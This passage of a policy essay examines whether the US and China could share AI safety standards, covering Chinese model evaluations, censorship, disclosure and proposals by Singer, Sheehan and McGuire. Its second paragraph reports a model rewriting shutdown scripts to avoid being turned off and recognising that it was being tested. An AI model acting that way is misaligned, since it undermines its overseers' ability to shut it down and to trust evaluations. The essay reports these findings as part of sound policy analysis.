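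The most detailed Chinese test of severe risks is probably Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (November 2026). DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, paid for it but could not review or veto the findings. Concordia tested the model's abilities in cyberattack, biology, chemistry, manipulation and loss of control, with and without additional guardrails. It also compared the model with other Chinese models and one from OpenAI.

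DeepSeek's model was less dangerous than the strongest models in all five areas. It could not carry out a complete cyberattack on a live target by itself, though it beat human baselines on some biology benchmarks. It rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being turned off in 40% of the relevant cases without guardrails and in 12% with them. Concordia AI advises caution about this result, since the model often recognised that it was in a test. When attackers adapted their methods to its safeguards, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100.

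An American agency that wanted to rely on a Chinese result would need to know which model the testers used, whether its safeguards were on, how hard the testers tried to defeat those safeguards and whether the model detected that it was being tested. Concordia's assessment covers all four. CAICT usually publishes its results without naming the models, so nobody abroad could use those results to decide whether a particular product was safe.

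### Censorship in safety standards

Another objection is that Chinese safety standards are partly instruments of censorship. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) warns that the Chinese understanding of safe AI differs fundamentally from the Western one, and the standards' use of the phrase "core socialist values" is good evidence of this. TC260's 2024 requirements for generative AI services list 31 risks, starting with content that violates those values, such as incitement to overthrow the state. Developers must also assemble a bank of questions their model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of a sample from it.

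The political side of China's concept of AI safety may be growing. The advocacy group Human Rights in China (HRIC, 2026) cites a July 2026 study that found political requirements increasingly embedded in technical standards for generative AI.

How much this difference in meaning harms shared standards depends on what the two countries try to share. A test of whether a model helps people grow a pathogen needs no political content, and either country could run it. But if the United States recognised a general Chinese certificate that a model is "safe", it would be accepting a judgement that rests partly on how well the model censors its answers.

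Some overlap between safety and censorship would remain even in narrow technical work. Version 3.0 of the Framework lists attacks that trick a model into bypassing its guardrails and producing illegal information. A defence against these attacks could stop a model from explaining how to make a bomb, and also from discussing the 1989 Tiananmen massacre. American labs that help improve such defences cannot control what a Chinese developer uses them to block.

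Siddiqui and colleagues found that Chinese evaluations focus more on politically sensitive material and less on capabilities relevant to national security. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged in late 2025 that very advanced AI might escape human control, but ranked this as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. That ranking depends on a judgement about timing, so evidence such as the incidents described in version 3.0 should change it.

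### What Chinese companies do

At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, companies promised to publish frameworks stating the level at which they would consider severe risks intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. Zhipu AI, now called Z.AI, was the major Chinese developer that signed, but it had not published a framework by the February 2025 deadline. Chinese companies have since made commitments at home, including a set on agent safety that 13 of them signed in February 2026.

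More recent evidence concerns disclosure, which is only part of what the Seoul signatories promised. SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies, including Z.AI, had released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It found safety test results for 31 of them, and only nine of those had results available by launch, as China Economic Review (2026) reports in *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models*.

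The percentage somewhat overstates the problem because it counts a minor model from 2021 as much as a flagship from 2026 and leaves out any tests that companies ran but did not publish. Without a matching count for American companies, it is also hard to know how unusual the Chinese record is. But nine results at launch in almost six years is still very few, and foreign regulators cannot recognise tests they have not seen.

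Chinese AI companies showed signs of change in late 2026. AI Safety in China reported a staged release of Z.AI's GLM-5.3, a new safety department at ByteDance and efforts to curb the hacking abilities of Moonshot's Kimi. Thorbecke (2026) argues in *The AI arms race has a new front* that safety is becoming harder for the Chinese industry to treat as a side issue. Most of these steps are too recent to show whether companies will keep them up when doing so is costly.

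### Carnegie's account of how Chinese views changed

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) considers Chinese interest in severe AI risks at least partly sincere. By its account, AI safety became a legitimate policy concern in China, though it ranked below economic growth. After the first global AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023, Chinese experts with international connections set up the China AI Safety and Development Association, which could discuss frontier risks abroad and still fit domestic politics. Its leaders include the former diplomat Fu Ying and the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao. According to Carnegie, such experts seem genuinely worried about catastrophe and want common international standards to prevent it.

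This account fits the mixed evidence better than the claims that China ignores severe risks or that it shares American priorities. The experts' concerns now appear in TC260's Framework and in Shanghai AI Lab's tests, where people like Zhou have influence. They appear much less in emergency guidelines and product launches, where regulators and companies weigh safety against other goals. Carnegie's reply does not refute the censorship objection, since an expert can fear a runaway model and still work under a regulator that requires political controls. But a narrow test for weapons or loss of control would not require the two countries to agree on the rest of what *anquan* means.

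## What the two countries could safely standardize, and the case against trying

Even if both countries wanted the same narrow test, developing it together might be unwise. Engineers from one country who explain how they check a model for hacking skills may also teach the other country's engineers how to draw those skills out. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to judge which kinds of joint work are most dangerous.

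### Four risks of working with a rival

Joint safety research could make AI more capable everywhere. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model towards the ones they prefer, which can make it both safer and more useful. Joint work could also help a country's rival more than the country itself. It could expose secrets beyond AI, since researchers who estimate how badly an AI system could damage a country's computer networks need to know where those networks are weak. It could also let a hostile partner commit sabotage, such as by hiding a backdoor in software that both sides use.

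Bucknall and colleagues rated four areas of work against these risks.

| | Advances AI generally | Helps a rival more | Exposes secrets | Allows sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Shared protocols** | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| **Verification research** | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| **Evaluations** | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
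| **Shared infrastructure** | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

Protocols are written procedures and best practices, including standards. They score well because their drafters mostly write down what both sides already know. Neither side needs access to the other's models, and the drafters can leave out subjects that touch on national security.

Verification means checking a specific claim, such as how much computing power a lab used to train a model, without looking for other information. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let each other fly over their territory with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. An inspector in a data centre might still notice what security systems it has, and a partner who helps design the checking method might build in a way to fake compliance. To reduce the second risk, Bucknall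 and colleagues suggest developing these methods in public and paying outsiders to find flaws.

Evaluations are riskier because a good evaluator tries to get the best performance out of a model. Researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and some developers have since built the instruction into their products. A rival that learns such techniques can use them to improve its own models. Anyone trying to build a better hacking model can also use a precise test of hacking ability to measure progress, and tests for biological or nuclear weapons risks draw on specialist knowledge that governments guard closely.

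Shared infrastructure ranges from software to computing clusters, so its risks vary widely. A cluster that two countries build for safety research could also be used to train a dangerous system. Sharing a general testing tool such as Inspect, the British software that Shanghai AI Lab already uses, poses much less risk.

These ratings are the researchers' judgements, not measurements. None is worse than "moderate", and Bucknall and colleagues say explicitly that they are not advising countries to avoid joint work on evaluations. They left the benefits of each area for later research. That omission matters because a protocol that only records common knowledge is safe to share but may not change what anybody does.

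### Frameworks, incident reports and stolen models

Bucknall and colleagues suggest several subjects for shared protocols, including developers' safety frameworks. Governments could agree on how to assess these documents, what level of risk is unacceptable and what a company should do when a model reaches it. The outline of a framework seems easy to share, but the thresholds are harder, because a rule that a company must stop when its model can help make a pathogen is of little use without a test for that ability. A shared framework therefore carries some of the same risks as shared evaluations.

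Incident reporting has less of this problem. The two countries could agree on what counts as an AI incident, how serious it must be to be reported, what the report should contain, and who should receive it. Each could then run its own reporting system and decide which reports to share with the other. This would also give the two governments a clearer idea of what to send through their new incident channel.

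Another candidate is security for model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copies them has the model. A company must keep its own defences secret, but countries could agree on general methods for protecting weights and for letting an outsider confirm that the protection is adequate. ISO's standards for cryptography are a useful precedent, since countries worked on them together while keeping their own secure systems. But a standard against theft does little for a developer that gives its weights away. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) points out that China's models are almost all open source. American labs would therefore probably have more use for this standard than Chinese ones.

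### Singer's proposal to discuss testing

Singer wants the two governments to begin with how to test models for extreme risks. For example, officials could discuss how to organise red teaming. But the Bucknall paper, which Singer co-wrote, describes this kind of testing as one of the riskier areas for cooperation.

The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Singer would exclude the most sensitive parts of testing from cooperation. Neither country would explain how it prompts models to disclose sensitive data, or share the specialist knowledge it feeds into them in fields such as biology. He also wants the US government to involve frontier developers, who know best which details would reveal sensitive information, while remembering that these companies have their own interests.

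These limits answer much of Bucknall's concern, but they also make it harder for one country to rely on the other's results. If a Chinese team will not say which prompts it tried, the Americans cannot tell whether a model lacks a dangerous ability or the team failed to find it. Singer's talks could improve testing in both countries and still leave mutual recognition a long way off. Secure computing environments might eventually help. Early trials suggest they can keep test data private during an evaluation, according to Bucknall and colleagues.

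### Sheehan's "AI safety in parallel"

Sheehan (2026) notes in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* that even leading scientists do not know how to keep AI safe as it grows more powerful. While they work this out, he considers it "far less important" for the two countries to do the same things than for both to get better at building AI safely. Each country would act for its own security, whatever the other did, and they would share warnings about new threats and some methods for detecting dangerous abilities.

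Sheehan differs here from Cihon, who expects labs to skip burdensome precautions unless outside pressure makes them all comply. Sheehan expects countries to adopt more precautions out of self-interest. In the earlier example of two labs, this amounts to assuming that a country gains more from a precaution than the one point lost by adopting it. That is plausible for a model that might escape its developer's control and damage systems at home, but less so when most of the harm would fall on foreigners, as it might if criminals abroad misused a model that anyone can download.

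Sheehan does see some value in standards. He thinks the United States could learn from China's system of mandatory registration and testing, which relies on technical standards written by experts from industry, universities and government. He would not copy China's controls on speech.

His talks would not require trust either. American officials cannot simply believe a Chinese official who claims to take a risk "very seriously", but in a long technical conversation they can often tell whether the other side has thought hard about the problem. Such talks could make each government less likely to assume that the other is ignoring safety, though they would not prove that China will act.

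Sheehan would decide what to share by weighing a technique's effect on safety against its effect on capability. If it made a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable, he would probably want even an adversary to have it. If "25% safer" means a quarter fewer harmful accidents per use, total accidents would fall unless people used the model over a third more often, and a 2% gain in capability seems unlikely to cause that by itself.

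This calculation has two problems. Greater safety is itself a reason to use a model more, because a bank or an army may adopt a system it previously thought too unreliable. The calculation also covers only accidents, and if the Chinese military deliberately used the model against the United States, better reliability would make it a better weapon. Sheehan's rule therefore works best for techniques that prevent harm neither government wants, such as a terrorist attack or a model that resists control. Even for these, there is no agreed unit of safety for measuring the 25%. When a direct technical exchange looks too risky, Sheehan suggests that the two sides discuss their broader approaches to testing instead.

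Singer and Sheehan both reject "chips for safety", a deal in which the United States would loosen its export controls on advanced chips in return for Chinese safety commitments. Sheehan argues that the problem of AI safety keeps changing, so progress takes a sustained desire to solve it, which a country is unlikely to have if it is only making a concession. If Chinese officials came mainly to bargain over chips, he thinks the Americans should walk away.

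### McGuire's case for pressure first

Chris McGuire, who led US-China AI policy at the National Security Council under President Biden, thinks the Chinese government is not ready for a serious agreement. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written before the May 2026 summit, he accepts that both countries would suffer if terrorists used AI to make a biological weapon. But he argues that Beijing worries more about falling behind the United States and sees safety talks as a way to get technology it needs to catch up. He points to China's focus on chip controls at Geneva in 2024 and its long reluctance to accept arms control. He adds that American and Soviet negotiators achieved little until the Cuban Missile Crisis frightened both governments, and that Chinese leaders have had no such experience.

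McGuire sees three ways to change Beijing's position. The United States could loosen its chip controls and hope for good behaviour, wait for an AI disaster to change minds, or, as he prefers, apply "maximum pressure" by closing the gaps in its export controls. By his estimate China was eight months behind, and much tighter controls could extend that lag to 18 or 24 months. He thinks Beijing would then fear American AI enough to want limits on both sides, and would expect the United States to catch it if it cheated. McGuire would allow a dialogue in the meantime, but only about safety.

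This argument is partly persuasive. TC260's own Framework treats American chip controls as a safety risk, which suggests that Chinese officials would find it hard to keep the two subjects apart. But the plan also depends on Washington accepting limits on American AI when its lead is largest and it has the least reason to do so. Sheehan's objection to treating safety as a concession also applies to concessions made under pressure. And McGuire himself writes that AI models are doubling in capability every four months, so a year of pressure would leave the two countries negotiating over models eight times as capable.

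McGuire's claim that nobody could verify a deal limiting China's AI is better supported. Bucknall and colleagues say that methods for checking how computing hardware is used are at an early stage. This strengthens the case for joint verification research, because without that research his objection would still apply after the pressure had worked.

MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for the Brookings Institution, reply that McGuire is judging the dialogue as if it were an arms control negotiation. They want specialists from both governments to meet regularly and exchange methods for dealing with a short list of risks: cyberattacks, weapons, and unreliable systems that could damage critical infrastructure. Neither side would make its actions depend on the other's. They take the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons as a model, because each president already thought humans should keep control and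 the two only had to negotiate when and how to announce it. They would keep export controls out of the talks and not use the talks to hold back Chinese AI. They note that McGuire does not think tighter controls would rule out cooperation on safety.

This answers the charge of bad faith fairly well, since a government cannot break a promise it has not made. China could still learn more than it taught, so the exchange would need limits like Singer's. The approach also gives up a lot, because MacCarthy and Schonander do not want the parties to aim for a treaty "or even shared norms". Their dialogue could withstand McGuire's criticism, but it is not meant to produce the common standards Cihon had in mind.

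### American policy on Chinese influence

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, calls for the government to promote American AI systems, hardware and standards around the world, and one of its aims is to "Counter Chinese Influence in International Governance Bodies". The full text, archived online as AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), accuses Chinese companies of trying to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. It directs the State and Commerce departments to use their position in standards bodies to promote innovation and American values and to "counter authoritarian influence".

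The plan also directs CAISI, the American testing center, to study whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points and whether foreign systems contain backdoors. These are reasonable things for a government to check, but Chinese officials may hesitate to share test methods with the agency that investigates their companies.

American policy became more forceful in 2026. In its strategic plan for 2026 to 2030, the State Department says it expects partners who use American technology to prefer American standards. It will make licences "contingent on support" at bodies such as the ITU, and create new forums where it sees weaknesses that the United States can fix. The commentary *New Department of State Strategic Plan Calls for Radical Change* objects that this would bring coercion into a system built on consensus, and that China or Europe could do the same. It is unclear how the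 department would carry out the threat, and the language may be partly for show. NIST (2026) still promises an "industry-led, market-driven, and voluntary" approach, with more American leadership.

Supporters of a tougher policy worry about both commerce and values. In the German Marshall Fund's *Technology Standards as Foreign Policy* (2026), Shotaro Nagino argues that China's growing role in setting standards lets it favour its companies and its model of government. He wants the United States, Japan and Europe to be able to reject or counter standards that harm them. In *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (2026), Wong and Fedasiuk expect the spread of Beijing's regulatory standards to raise costs for American companies and help Chinese ones export their models.

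### What happened with 5G and at the ITU

Mobile telephony shows how much a country can gain from a standard. Companies whose patents are included in a standard can collect royalties from everyone who follows it. Cihon cites an estimate that the American company Qualcomm owned about 15% of 5G patents and Chinese companies, led by Huawei, about 10%. Huawei also got a coding method it supported into part of the 5G standard. In 2018 the US government blocked a foreign takeover of Qualcomm, partly because it feared that a weaker Qualcomm would give China more influence over 5G.

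Safety standards offer less commercial advantage, since a lab can ignore them and still sell its models. A common form for reporting incidents is unlikely to earn anyone much in royalties. In 2019, Cihon thought 5G had a larger effect on who wins and loses than AI standards would have in the short term.

The ITU is a more worrying case. Bucknall and colleagues describe how Chinese organisations have pushed through ITU standards that favour them. Because world trade rules favour international standards, China can then justify imposing these on foreign companies in its own market. They argue, however, that such misuse is "more the exception than the rule" and that the most influential standards bodies still work well.

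Their source for this reply is Sheehan and Feldgoise's *What Washington Gets Wrong About China and Technical Standards* (2023), so the two works are not independent evidence. Sheehan and Feldgoise examined comments that 15 American private-sector organisations, mostly industry associations, sent to NIST. One described a case of undue Chinese influence, and two more said that the concern existed. American standards professionals told them much the same in private. They acknowledge that companies may keep quiet for fear of angering Beijing, and they note a press report that Chinese participants in two telecoms meetings had orders to vote for Huawei's proposal. Their conclusion is tentative, and the comments date from 2021, before most work on frontier AI standards began.

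They find the ITU's standards arm weaker than ISO because its procedures are less rigorous and Chinese companies submit many poor proposals there, often to collect government subsidies. Some American companies have left as a result. The choice of venue therefore matters for AI. For example, CAICT made its offer to pool testing capacity at an ITU summit, and American labs have some reason to prefer to do such work elsewhere.

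Shutting China out would probably do more damage than its influence has done so far. American and European standards experts told Sheehan and Feldgoise that excluding China would likely destroy the international standards system. They recommend monitoring abuses and helping more Americans take part, since one engineer's participation can cost a company over $300,000 a year.

They think the best protection against a bad standard is that companies can ignore it. This is a problem for Cihon's argument, because companies can ignore a good safety standard too. If governments or large buyers made a standard compulsory, it could restrain developers, but any bias in it would also cost somebody money.

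Such a bias could arise in good faith. A rule that applied only above a certain amount of computing power would affect American labs first, because they have far more of it. A rule about publishing weights would mostly affect Chinese labs, and MacCarthy and Schonander expect Beijing to see American pressure on this subject as an attempt to hold back its industry. Either rule could be sensible on safety grounds, and the country it burdened would still suspect the other's motives. A shared definition of an AI incident would be easier to start with, because it favours neither side so obviously.
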